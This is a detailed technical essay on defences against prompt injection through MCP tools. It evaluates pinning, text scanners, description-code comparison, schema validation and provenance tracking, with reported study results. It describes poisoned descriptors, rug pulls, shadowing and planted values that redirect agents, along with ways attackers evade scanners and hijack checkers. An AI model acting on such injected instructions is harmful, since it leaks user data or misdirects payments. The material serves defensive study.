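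Signing still helps a user who has good reason to trust a particular publisher. It rules out impostors and changes made in transit, and it leaves evidence of who was responsible. The NSA recommends adding signatures and expiry times to MCP messages generally, so that attackers cannot alter a message or resend an old one.

### Code that changes behind an unchanged descriptor

The hash covers a tool's descriptor but not the server's code, which determines what the tool does. The calendar company could change the code so that `move_event` also copies the user's appointments to another address, and the hash would still match because the descriptor had not changed.

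Behaviour does change in this way, usually for innocent reasons. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers, eleven times over eleven weeks, with the servers' version numbers fixed. Seven tools' responses differed from the originals by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with updated content. Three more returned error messages in a new format after a reinstallation, because the servers allowed a range of versions for a library they depend on. The seventh recommended pages of Amazon's technical documentation, and its answers drifted until they no longer resembled the recorded ones. The researchers found no evidence of malice in any of the changes.

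ETDI partly addresses the risk that a tool's code changes while its descriptor stays the same. A provider may include in the signed definition a hash of the API contract, the formal description of the operations that the underlying service accepts. Changing the contract then requires a new version and a new approval. But the contract is also only a description, so the code can still change while the contract stays the same.

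Chen and colleagues propose pinning a tool's behaviour instead. When the user admits a tool, the software sends it a set of test inputs and records the responses. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those inputs and refuses the tool if the responses differ too much. The group tested this on eight tools replaced with altered versions. With eight test inputs, an exact comparison accepted 15% of the replacements. It accepted 0.6% with 32 inputs and none with 64. For two other tools, none of the recorded inputs triggered the altered behaviour, so the check accepted the replacements every time.

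Those two tools mattered in practice. In a test of 16 tasks involving altered tools, wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks without the check and in nine with it. The agent got full marks for task success in both cases, so an ordinary performance measure would not have revealed the wrong values.

More test inputs would not help the method catch a tool that returns correct answers while leaking data, because the tool's responses are the same as before. The method also has to run the tool, so Chen and colleagues restrict it to read-only tools and sandboxed calls. On a live calendar, `find_events` is safe to test but `move_event` is not, because it would change the user's schedule.

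### Tool results

Pinning can't check a tool's results because there is no fixed value to compare them against. `find_events` should return different results when the calendar changes, so pinning its descriptor doesn't block an instruction in an event's notes.

Trail of Bits added a separate, optional feature to mcp-context-protector that passes each tool response to a program trained to detect prompt injection. The wrapper withholds any response the program flags until the user has reviewed it. Unlike the comparison of descriptors, this check examines content and can both miss injections and flag harmless responses. Invariant Labs recommended controls on the flow of data between servers in addition to pinning.

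### Frequent updates and tired reviewers

Every legitimate update to a pinned tool also triggers a review. The hash is almost never wrong about whether something changed, but most changes are harmless, so using it to detect attacks would produce a high false positive rate. Trail of Bits expects users who see many such alerts to miss signs of malice or abandon the security tool.

The burden of reviewing changes to pinned descriptors depends on how often they change, and published figures give a rough idea. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. Of the tools the servers started with, 32.5% had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. Removed tools need little review because they introduce no new text, but the servers also added tools, each of which would need approval. Changed descriptions and new tools were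 the main kinds of change in the published packages. The figures cover each server's whole history, so they do not give a monthly rate.

Bharti found that 11.9% of registry entries changed in some respect within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. If the descriptors that servers send to clients changed as often as registry entries, a person with ten servers would have to review about one of them a month, which seems bearable. A company with 200 would have about 24 to review. Assuming the same rate is a large assumption, because registry descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters and the study did not observe the tool lists that agents load.

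The changes were also spread very unevenly across servers. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti followed for long enough never changed their entry during the study, while the busiest 5% accounted for 61% of all changes. New servers changed more than old ones. A user of a few well-established servers might therefore see almost no alerts, while a user who likes to try new ones might see many.

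For organisations with frequent updates, Trail of Bits suggests that security engineers review the changes centrally instead of individual users. Developers who build their own agents can also stop loading descriptors from the server. Vercel's *Generate static AI SDK tools from MCP servers* describes a program that copies the definitions into the developer's own source code, where they change only when a colleague reviews and accepts the edit. The agent still calls the original server, so the server's code can still change. Vercel says this approach prevents prompt injection through tool descriptions, which is true only if the copied description was harmless.

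### A descriptor that is harmful from the start

Trust on first use gives no protection if the first version is malicious. The software stores the hash of the malicious descriptor, finds the same hash on every later fetch and passes the text to the model each time. The adding tool in Invariant Labs' first demonstration needed no rug pull, because its description contained the instructions from the start. Pinning still helps against an attacker who expects a careful review and may prefer to change the descriptor afterwards. It blocks the later change, so the attacker has to include the harmful text in the version the reviewer sees.

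The usual reply is that a person should read the descriptor before approving it, and mcp-context-protector at least ensures they have the chance. A careful reader would have noticed the instructions in the adding tool, since a tool that adds numbers has no reason to access private files, but other cases would be harder. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* argues that people tend to consult AI assistants about subjects at the edge of their knowledge, where they would struggle to notice a small malicious change. That argument is about the commands and code that assistants propose, but it must also apply to a long technical description of an unfamiliar tool.

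Pinning preserves a reviewer's decision about a tool descriptor and applies it only to the exact text reviewed. It does not improve that decision, so its value depends on how well a person or program can judge from a descriptor's wording whether it is safe.

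## The case for inspecting what a descriptor says

Pinning can't be used to assess a descriptor that is new to an agent's software, because a hash doesn't show what instructions the text contains. Researchers have published two automated checks that can help with this first assessment. One scans the text for signs of an injected instruction. The other compares the description with the tool's code and looks for claims or demands that the code doesn't support.

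### Scanning the text

Shaikh and Montaruli, whose main experiment ran poisoned tools against many models and frameworks, also wrote a very simple scanner. It runs when the host registers a tool and relies on fixed text patterns, without a language model. It flags the tool if it finds instructions (such as a command verb followed by a tool's name or a web address), encoded content, or a description longer than 500 characters.

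They applied the scanner to the 95 tool descriptions in their 45 attack scenarios and to 125 harmless descriptions from ten public MCP servers.

| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Harmless descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pattern | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded content | 0 | 1 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The scanner rejected 20 of the attacks (44%) and wrongly flagged 7.2% of the harmless items. The instruction check caught all 20. The other two checks contributed only false alarms, three in total, so the scanner would have done better on this test without them.

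Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mention another tool on the same server, for example to tell the model which of two similar file-reading tools to use. Such advice is useful, but the false rule in Invariant Labs' shadowing attack was also an instruction about a different tool, and a text pattern can't distinguish the two.

In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the attacker's text was in another channel, such as a tool's results. No scanner of descriptions could have caught those attacks, so including them understates how well this one scans descriptions. The other scenarios expressed the instruction in a form that the patterns did not cover. Any fixed list of patterns has this weakness, because people can express the same request in a great many ways. Shaikh and Montaruli call description scanning a partial control and recommend combining it with change detection and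 checks on tool results.

### A scanner in use

Cisco publishes a scanner for MCP tools that includes rules in YARA, a format that malware analysts use to describe suspicious text. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) ran these rules unmodified on 142 tool descriptions, 48 of them malicious. The rules caught ten of the 48 malicious descriptions and wrongly flagged six of the 94 harmless ones.

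The scanner did no better in a test on running agents. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, altered real MCP servers to behave maliciously and recorded agents using them. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, a result the researchers describe as near random. That judgment is somewhat harsh, because in some of the 1,140 sessions the agent had a tampered server but the attack never took effect. If the scanner flagged a poisoned descriptor in one of those sessions, the researchers counted it as a false alarm.

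The researchers' explanation for the low detection rate is more useful than the rate itself. Of the 82 malicious alterations, 52 changed only the server's behaviour and not its descriptors, so the scanner had nothing to find. In the others, the rules looked for set phrases from published attacks, but the researchers had worded the same demands differently. Four detectors that used records of what the programs did on the machine caught 73% to 98% of the successful attacks, but they work only after the session is over, and three of them had trained on other sessions from the same collection.

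### Classifiers that learn from examples

Mattsson and colleagues also trained three text classifiers, and each sorted all 142 descriptions correctly. Every malicious example came from MCPTox, a published collection of poisoned tool descriptions, and every harmless one came from public code repositories, many of them run by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. A classifier can get a perfect score on such data by learning to tell the two sources apart, so the same accuracy should not be expected in practice. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores may mean the task was easy, and that their models would struggle with an attack that differs substantially from the MCPTox examples.

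They also examined which words moved one classifier's verdict. "Must", "should" and "will" pushed it towards malicious, while "get" and "details" pushed it towards harmless. This is worrying because legitimate descriptors often state requirements. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, a 2026 study of 1,856 MCP tools, found that 77% of parameter descriptions state operational constraints, such as what form an input must take. Tools' main descriptions are usually plainer, and 65% of them only say what the tool does. Mattsson and colleagues trained on main descriptions, so a classifier extended to cover parameter descriptions would have to handle far more harmless text that resembles its malicious examples.

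The classifier would also miss a shadowing attack, because it runs after the model has selected a tool and just before the call.

### Comparing the description with the code

A text scanner has to decide whether a sentence looks malicious. Checking whether a tool's code does what its description says is a more definite test. Security researchers have long done this for mobile apps by comparing the permissions an Android app requests with the functions its code calls.

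*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) applies the idea to poisoned tools. Its method gives a language model the tool's name, main code and any helper functions, and asks for a summary of what the code does, including its inputs, effects and return values. The model does not use the publisher's description at this stage. A second prompt then supplies the summary and the description and asks whether they match. If the description contains an action or requirement that the summary doesn't support, the model must answer no, with a short reason. The software treats a "no" as an injection.

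The summary for `find_events` would be that the code takes two dates and returns the calendar events between them. A description that also contained an instruction to open a private file would fail, however it was worded, because the code doesn't need that file.

The test set contained 503 tools, 126 of them harmless and 377 poisoned. To make the poisoned ones, the researchers inserted instructions from existing attack collections into ordinary descriptions and left the code alone. They compared their method with detectors that read only the description:

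| Method | Poisoned tools missed | Harmless tools flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with code, using Qwen3-14B | 3.5% | 12.7% | 93.8% |
| PromptArmor | 60.7% | 1.6% | 54.1% |
| DataSentinel, large version | 75.1% | 0.8% | 43.5% |
| DataSentinel, small version | 65.3% | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| Direct question to Qwen3-8B | 0% | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% | 14.3% |
| Flagging every tool | 0% | 100% | 75.0% |

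PromptArmor prompts a language model to find and remove injected instructions. DataSentinel gives a specially trained model the suspect text along with a small task that involves repeating a secret string. If the string is missing from the output, DataSentinel treats this as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. The perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable, which can catch gibberish but not an injection in fluent English. The direct-question method prompts a model to report whether the description contains an injection.

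The last row of the table is calculated for a program that flags every tool. It would be right 75% of the time because three quarters of the tools were poisoned. Qwen3-8B, when asked directly, scored barely higher by flagging nearly every tool. The two error rates are much more informative than accuracy on such an uneven set.

The comparison with the other detectors is also unequal, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, because only their method had access to the code. It is reasonable evidence that the code helps, but it doesn't show that their method is the best way to use it. The closest to a fair comparison is their test of Qwen3-8B with and without information about the code. When the model read only the description, it flagged 91.3% of harmless tools. When it compared the description with a summary of the code, it flagged 9.5% of the harmless tools and missed 7.4% of the poisoned ones.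 The prompts also differed, so the code may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is very large.

The reported error counts for Qwen3-14B differ slightly. The percentages imply 16 false alarms and 13 missed attacks, but the analysis of individual errors lists 15 and 16. Only the second pair gives 93.8% accuracy. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

In 14 of the 15 false alarms, a harmless description overstated what the code did, often because the benchmark used simplified code that only simulated the advertised analysis. In the other false alarm, the model got stuck in a loop and ran out of space to answer. The model overlooked the inserted instruction in 14 of the 16 misses. In the other two, the instruction partly hijacked the checker, which then failed to give its verdict in the required format. Because the checker also reads the attacker's text, it is open to the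 same kind of attack as the agent it protects.

Results also depended heavily on the model. Phi-4 missed about as few attacks as Qwen3-14B but flagged 31% of harmless tools. Mistral-7B missed 56% of the attacks. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model that found only seven of the 377 poisoned tools. Part of the drop came from technical failures rather than wrong classifications, since 75 tools were too long for Vicuna to process and another 65 of its answers were in an unusable format. All five models were small by current standards, and Song and colleagues leave larger ones to future work.

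### Descriptions that are wrong without being malicious

The false alarms in that test came partly from artificial code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 real tools from 2,214 Python servers. It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. The most common kind, about a third of the cases, was a description that claimed abilities the code lacked. Many mismatches probably have ordinary causes, such as a developer changing the code without updating the description.

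Even a checker that compared text and code perfectly would flag about one real tool in ten, and most of those flags would have nothing to do with injection, which is discouraging for anyone looking for poisoned descriptors. Some of the flags would still be useful to users. One tool in the study was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange but placed the order without asking.

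Shi and colleagues also found that the wording of the prompt affects how many mismatches the model catches. They checked 400 real tools by hand, half of which their system had flagged. The model caught only 47% of the true mismatches when the prompt asked whether the description and code were consistent. It caught all of them when the prompt asked whether they were inconsistent, but 21% of its alerts were wrong. The full system asks both questions and uses a third prompt to settle disagreements. It caught 97% of the mismatches, and 4% of its alerts were wrong.

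The 97% detection rate is probably too high for the whole collection, because flagged tools made up half of the sample but only about a ninth of the tools with usable descriptions. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample had mismatches. At that rate, the system would have missed nearly 400 mismatches in the full collection, and its detection rate would be about 83%.

Their system looks for mismatches between the description and the code in both directions, whereas Song and colleagues look mainly for demands in the description that the code does not support. It might therefore detect the altered servers in King and colleagues' test, which kept an honest-looking descriptor but changed the code behind it. In a set of artificial examples, it caught 119 of 120 tools with undisclosed effects, such as sending data elsewhere or changing file permissions.

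### Replacing the description

If the code is a better guide than the publisher's text, a host could discard the text and generate its own from the code. In *TRUSTDESC*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that isolates the code relevant to one tool, has a language model write a description from it, and then runs the tool on sample tasks to remove statements that turn out to be false.

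The system is partly meant to detect poisoning that contains no instructions. A publisher can praise a tool so that models choose it over its rivals, which might bring in fees or more traffic. The researchers show a real case in which a model used a tool with a glowing description even though the user had asked for a competitor's. A scanner that searches for commands will find little in such a description, and checking whether the praise is true requires looking at the tool's code.

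In tests on 52 real tools, the generated descriptions raised the rate of completed tasks by 4.3% on average. Each description cost about 1.3 cents and took about 26 seconds to generate. Agents became less likely to select deliberately worsened copies of tools, but they still selected copies without security checks 41.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% for copies missing one main function and 14.5% for copies missing two. Missing security checks are apparently harder to detect from a description than missing functions.

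### What an alert is worth

About 96% of the alerts from Song and colleagues' checker are correct on a test set in which three out of four tools are poisoned. A real catalogue would presumably contain a far smaller proportion of poisoned tools, so a smaller share of the alerts would be correct.

If a hypothetical 1% of tools were poisoned, 1,000 tools would include ten poisoned ones and 990 harmless ones. A checker that misses 3.5% of poisoned tools and flags 12.7% of harmless ones would catch about ten poisoned tools and raise about 126 false alerts. About ten of the 136 alerts, or 7%, would be real.

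Under the same assumption, PromptArmor, one of the detectors with poor accuracy scores, would find only about four of the ten poisoned tools, but it would raise about 16 false alerts, so about one alert in five would be real. Its false positive rate is based on wrongly flagging two of 126 harmless tools, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Which checker is preferable depends on whether missed attacks or wasted reviews do more harm.

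A 7% hit rate would be too low for a program that blocked tools automatically, since the program would withhold one harmless tool in eight. The rate is much more acceptable for choosing which descriptions people should read. A reviewer who read only the flagged descriptions would read 136 instead of 1,000 and could expect to see nearly all of the poisoned ones. As with pinning, though, a long run of false alerts could make the reviewer careless.

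### Missing, misleading and honest code

A descriptor cannbe compared with the server's code if a remote server gives the client only descriptors and results, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Publishing the source code would only partly solve this problem, because a client cannot readily confirm that the server is running the published version. When the code is unavailable, the client can still scan the descriptor's text, with the weaknesses already described.

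An attacker who supplies the code can also write it to deceive the checker. Song and colleagues assume the code is harmless and did not test deceptive code. *TRUSTDESC* did test it, using misleading names in the code, even though its system strips comments and shortens long names before the model reads it. Over 15 rounds in which the attacker could adapt, the attack's success rate varied between 44.7% and 67.4% with no steady rise. The paper regards the lack of a rise as resilience, but the rate was never low.

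Finally, a matching description does not make a tool safe. If a tool's description states that it uploads every document it reads to its publisher, and its code does that, comparing the two finds nothing wrong. Accurately described tools can also be dangerous in combination, and a check that reads one tool at a time could pass all of them. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that arise only when an agent uses several tools on a server in sequence, such as one that writes files and one that runs commands. On a sample of 100 servers, they reproduced 19 of the 20 weaknesses their analysis reported.

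## The case for schema validation

Pinning and scanning deal with a tool's descriptor, while schema validation checks the form of the data that passes through the tool. Programmers have long used such checks to catch malformed data. As a defence against prompt injection, a strict enough schema is meant to leave an attacker nowhere to write an instruction.

### A schema for a flight lookup

MCP tools declare their inputs and outputs in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing the form of JSON data. Suppose a travel assistant has a tool that takes a flight number and a date and returns the flight's status. Its output schema could look like this:

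```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "flight":  { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{2}[0-9]{1,4}$" },
    "departs": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):[0-5][0-9]$" },
    "status":  { "type": "string", "enum": ["on time", "delayed", "cancelled"] },
    "delay_minutes": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 1440 },
    "gate":    { "type": "string", "maxLength": 4 }
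  },
  "required": ["flight", "departs", "status"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Every result must contain the three fields in the `required` list. The status must be one of three phrases, the delay must be a whole number of minutes up to a full day, and the gate can have at most four characters. One pattern accepts only strings shaped like a flight number, and the other accepts only strings shaped like a 24-hour time. The last line rejects any field that the schema does not name. Developers can easily forget that line, and without it JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields. They can also mistake the `format` keyword for a check. It can label a string as a date or an email address, but in the current version of JSON Schema, validators do not test the value by default, so this schema uses a pattern for the departure time instead.

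Suppose the tool returns this:

```json
{ "flight": "ZX204", "departs": "08:25", "status": "delayed",
  "delay_minutes": 40, "gate": "B36" }
```

The required fields are present, every value fits its rule, and there are no extra fields, so the software passes the result to the model. The next day the tool returns this:

```json
{ "flight": "ZX204", "departs": "08:25", "status": "delayed, crew late",
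  "delay_minutes": "40", "remarks": "Coffee available at the gate" }
```

This result fails in three places. The status is not on the list, the quotation marks make the delay a string instead of a number, and the schema declares no `remarks` field. The missing gate is not an error because the gate is optional. Nothing here is malicious, and the airline may have updated its server carelessly. The validator checks only the form, so it would reject an attack for the same reasons.

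The software also has to keep rejected text from reaching the model through error messages, because some validators quote the offending value in them.

### Arguments, results and messages

When the model requests a tool call, software can check the arguments against the input schema before the tool runs. This can limit what a misled model can do with the tool. If a tool for sending reports accepts only five named colleagues as recipients, the agent can't use it to send a report to a stranger. The check cannot keep an injection out, because the model has already read whatever is in its context by the time it requests the call.

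A check on the tool's result runs before the model reads the data, so it can keep an injected instruction out of the context.

Developers can also validate the messages that one agent passes to another. The support agent in the earlier example sent its proposed fix to an agent that installs software. If that message could contain only a product number from an approved list, it could not include a download link. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, recommends fixed schemas, required field names and fixed lists of values between the steps of a workflow. It concludes that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk but do not fully remove it, which is more cautious and more accurate than its earlier statement that these constraints eliminate the free-form channels attackers exploit.

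### The rules in MCP

The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 requires servers to validate all tool inputs and to make structured results match any output schema they declare. It strongly recommends, but does not require, that clients validate those results. For security, the stricter requirement should be on clients, because a malicious server will not follow the rules and the client is the side that needs protection.

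The Model Context Protocol (2026) also loosened its rules on schemas in that revision. According to *SEP-2106*, the proposal behind the change (McBride and Hungerford, 2026), an input schema could previously use only three keywords at its top level, and a structured result had to be an object. Input and output schemas can now use all of JSON Schema, so a developer can state, for example, that a lookup needs either an identifier or a name. Tool arguments must still form an object, but a structured result can be any JSON value, such as a list of flights. The proposal is stricter than the specification about checking, because it requires implementations to keep validating all inputs and outputs.

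More expressive schemas also give a hostile server more ways to attack a client. A schema can refer to a definition at a web address, and a client that fetched it automatically could end up requesting pages on its own company's internal network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) therefore forbids automatic fetching. It also recommends limiting a schema's depth or the time spent validating it, because a deliberately convoluted schema could tie up the validator.

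A larger gap exists because a tool result can carry data in both a structured field and an ordinary text field, and the output schema governs only the structured one. The specification recommends that servers also copy the data into the text field for older clients, but the two fields need not match. In one of the specification's examples, the structured field holds a list of two users and the text field holds a sentence about them. A client could validate the structured field and then give the model the text field.

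Many clients do give the model the text. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey by Hungerford's research project last updated in June 2026, examined the source code of 18 open-source clients, counting one twice because its Python and .NET versions differ. Of the 19 entries, ten passed the model only the text field, five passed both fields when both were present, and four gave priority to the structured data. The survey also covered 22 popular servers. Three sent structured data, 18 sent only text, and one declared output schemas in its code but dropped them before sending anything. The survey predates the July revision and does not record which clients validate. Still, an output-schema check would have had nothing to examine on most of those servers.

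### Numbers and choices from a list

The case for schema validation is strongest for fields that cannot hold a sentence. An attacker who controls the flight server can choose which of the three statuses the agent receives but can't add a fourth. A delay of 900 minutes may be false, but it contains no instruction. Like pinning, the check is deterministic and doesn't depend on recognising an attack, and it adds almost no overhead with a schema of reasonable size.

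In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three applications on this principle. In each, a quarantined agent reads the untrusted text, and a privileged agent chooses the actions. The quarantined agent can send the privileged one only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a developer-vetted list. The researchers also capped the length of any list of values, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

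In the first application, the privileged shopping agent never reads product reviews. A quarantined agent scores each review from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and for its relevance, and the privileged agent receives the median scores. An injected review diverted an unprotected agent from the right product in 31.7% of cases but never diverted the protected one. The task was hard, and the protected and unprotected agents each completed about 22% of 500 shopping requests. In the second application, an agent arranges meetings by email and receives the other person's messages only as a list of time slots. Attacks made an unprotected agent leak the user's calendar in 63% of email threads but failed against the protected agent, which still arranged about 90% of the meetings.

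The third application fixes software bugs. Its quarantined agent had to reduce each bug report to categories, file numbers and line numbers. This cut attack success from 98.9% to zero, but it also cut the share of 180 bugs fixed from 68.3% to 45%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop in fixes to the loss of ordinary language, which is important for explaining a bug.

The zeros are expected from the design, and the researchers tried only one injection text per application, so the tests mainly confirm that the software worked as intended. The task-completion figures are more informative. They suggest that narrow types reduce task completion only a little when the useful information is a score or a time, but a great deal when it is an explanation. Finding a suitable schema also takes work, and the one for bug reports needed considerable testing.

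### Tool-result parsing

A developer cannot design a schema by hand for every task a general assistant might receive. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (January 2026) had a language model write the schema during the task. They started from the premise that tools return more data than agents need. An agent that wants one email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker could have written instructions.

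Their first module, ParseData, starts when the agent decides to call a tool. It prompts the model to specify the data it expects, the format and any logical limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, the model receives this specification with the raw result and extracts only the data needed for the next step. For the flight lookup, the model might expect one departure time in hours and minutes and discard everything else.

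The defense from Yu and colleagues resembles schema validation but gives a weaker guarantee, because a language model extracts the data and applies the format, and it has to read the attacker's text to do so. They argue that injected instructions cannot satisfy the format requirements, which is true when the expected data is a departure time but not when it is a paragraph of text.

The second module, CheckTool, is for long text. To summarize an email, for example, the agent needs the entire body, so ParseData may leave an injection in place. CheckTool gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it doesn't, the text goes to the agent. If it does, the software can either reject the text or tell a model which tool was triggered and have it remove the passages responsible.

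The researchers tested the modules on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out 97 everyday user tasks with simulated bank accounts, workplace chat, travel bookings and office software. They used three open-weight models and three standard styles of injection, and compared their method with four existing defences. One of these, the tool filter, has a model select in advance the tools a task needs, so that an injection cannot call any others. The table gives results for the most successful style of attack.

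| Model and defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, tool filter | 65.0% | 56.9% | 5.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ParseData then CheckTool | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, none | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, tool filter | 44.3% | 35.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70b, ParseData then CheckTool | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
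| Qwen3-32b, none | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32b, tool filter | 72.2% | 65.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-32b, ParseData then CheckTool | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

Very few attacks succeed against the two modules, but the agents become much less useful. Without an attack, Qwen3-32b completed 81 of the 97 tasks undefended and 44 with both modules. Yu and colleagues describe task success under attack as competitive, which is fair for gpt-oss-120b but overstates the results for the other two models. The tool filter let more attacks through but preserved far more of the agents' usefulness.

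Much of Qwen's loss came from CheckTool. Qwen completed 63.9% of tasks with ParseData alone and 42.3% with CheckTool alone. The researchers found that models with stronger reasoning extracted data more accurately but more often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted something the task needed. The evidence for that pattern is weak because it comes from only three models. Giving ParseData the whole conversation raised Qwen's score to 72.2% but lowered Llama's from 38.1% to 25.8%.

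ParseData alone was still a strong defence. The paper gives average attack rates of 1.7%, 1.6% and 0.8% for the three models, but these averages include the runs without an attack, in which the rate is zero by definition. Across only the three attacks, the averages are about 2.3%, 2.1% and 1.0%, compared with 11% to 14% for undefended agents.

Running CheckTool before ParseData reduced the average attack rate a little further, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack. With the checks in that order, Qwen completed 37.1% of tasks without an attack and 49.3% under the strongest attack. Yu and colleagues suggest that the extra processing causes mistakes when there is nothing to remove and helps when there is. That might explain why attacks did little harm, but it hardly explains why they would improve the agent's performance.

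The tests do not measure whether an attack changes what the agent writes, which matters a great deal for poisoned suggestions. CheckTool treats text as safe if it triggers no tool call, but an agent summarising the support ticket in the earlier example could recommend the repair program without calling another tool. AgentDojo mainly measures unauthorised actions, so a low attack rate on it is weak evidence that the defence prevents such recommendations. The tests also used standard attacks rather than ones adapted to this defence.

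### Valid strings that contain instructions

Suppose the airline adds a `notice` field to the flight schema, a string of up to 300 characters, and uses it to tell passengers to drop their bags at Terminal 2. An injected instruction that fits within the limit would also pass validation, because the schema restricts the text's type and length but not its meaning. A lower limit would block longer instructions, but any limit that allows a useful notice also allows a short command.

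Emails, documents and summaries can't be restricted to a type narrower than free text. Even tools with more regular data often return prose. *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a post on Apple's developer forum, complains that a tool for listing Xcode's open windows did not return the structured data its output schema requires. The schema quoted in the post requires only one field, a string called `message` that describes all the windows, so any text would satisfy it. Ten of the 22 servers in Hungerford's survey converted their data into prose, lightly formatted text or something similar before sending it, in one case discarding the relevance scores that came with search results.

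In MCP, the server defines its own output schema, so validating a result against that schema shows only that the server followed its own declaration. A malicious server can declare its output as a single string, and any text it returns will pass.

An output schema can carry the attack, just as the notes in an input schema can. Under the specification, one purpose of an output schema is to guide models in using returned data, so a host may well show the model the schema, including the field names and permitted values that the server's developer chose. A list of permitted values from an untrusted server is therefore very different from the vetted lists that Jacob and colleagues rely on.

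### Well-formed values that are wrong

A value chosen by an attacker can also fit a narrow type. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the agent looks up the doctor's email address but finds one that an attacker has planted. The planted value has the form of an email address and the agent uses the tool the user intended, so neither ParseData nor CheckTool would flag the attack. The researchers knew of no comprehensive benchmark for attacks that change a tool's arguments in this way.

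Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their definition of prompt injection because a false statement does not replace the agent's task. This boundary is reasonable for a technical claim, but a user whose payment goes to the wrong person is harmed either way. The two can also be hard to separate in practice. In the expense records described earlier, the wrong payee came from an injected rule but ended up as an ordinary company name in the correct field.

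Logical limits can exclude impossible values, such as a delay of minus 40 minutes, but not false values that are plausible. If a false result lists a flight as cancelled, the agent may rebook a passenger whose plane is about to leave on time.

### Narrower fields and separate handling of free text

One reply to these objections is to use less free text. The airline's notice could become a terminal number and a code for the type of change, and the agent could write the sentence itself. The bug-fixing results show how much such a conversion can reduce an agent's performance when the details are hard to list in advance.

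The agent can also set the schema before it sees the data. In *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the main agent declares the fields and types it wants with each tool call, such as a list of colleagues' names and email addresses. A separate worker agent reads the raw result and returns an object with those fields. The server doesn't choose the fields, so a hostile result can't add new ones.

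On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, this separation alone reduced attack success from 30.7% to 2.2%, but task completion without an attack also fell, from 63.5% to 56.1%. Adding one model that reviews the workers' tool calls and another that removes suspected instructions reduced attack success to 0.8% and raised task completion to 64.4%.

Schema validation explains less of the improvement than the paper's summary suggests. The main agent accepts anything that parses as a JSON object, and the declared schema only guides the worker, although the summary describes the returned values as schema-validated. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still carry an attacker's words. The improvement more likely comes from keeping the long raw result out of the main agent's context. In their tests without defenses, injections in a four-step task succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived at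 the first step and 15.4% when they arrived at the second. This fits their view that text left in the context has repeated chances to influence the model.

When a task needs free text, developers can keep it away from the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted text, and the software stores its output in a variable. The privileged model, which chooses the actions, can direct the software to show that variable to the user or put it in an email, but it never reads the contents. An instruction in the airline's notice could then reach the passenger's screen without entering the context of the model that makes bookings.

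Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent passes a meeting's description along as a variable without reading it, but still writes it into the user's calendar. The next assistant that looks up that day's events will receive the description as ordinary notes, unless the software still has a record that an outsider wrote it. *Design Patterns* gives a related case in which an injection in calendar data cannot add actions to the agent's plan but can change the content of an email the agent sends to a colleague.

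## The case for tracking provenance

When an agent copies an outsider's words into a calendar or a report, it usually loses the record of where they came from. Taint labels preserve that record. Software labels data from an untrusted source when it arrives, gives the same label to anything computed from that data, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, places current designs for tracking provenance in the tradition of information-flow control. This approach dates back to the 1970s and regulates which data may reach which parts of a system.

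### How labels combine

A label can be a set of sources. When software computes a new value from two others, the new value takes the sources of both:

label(f(x, y)) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

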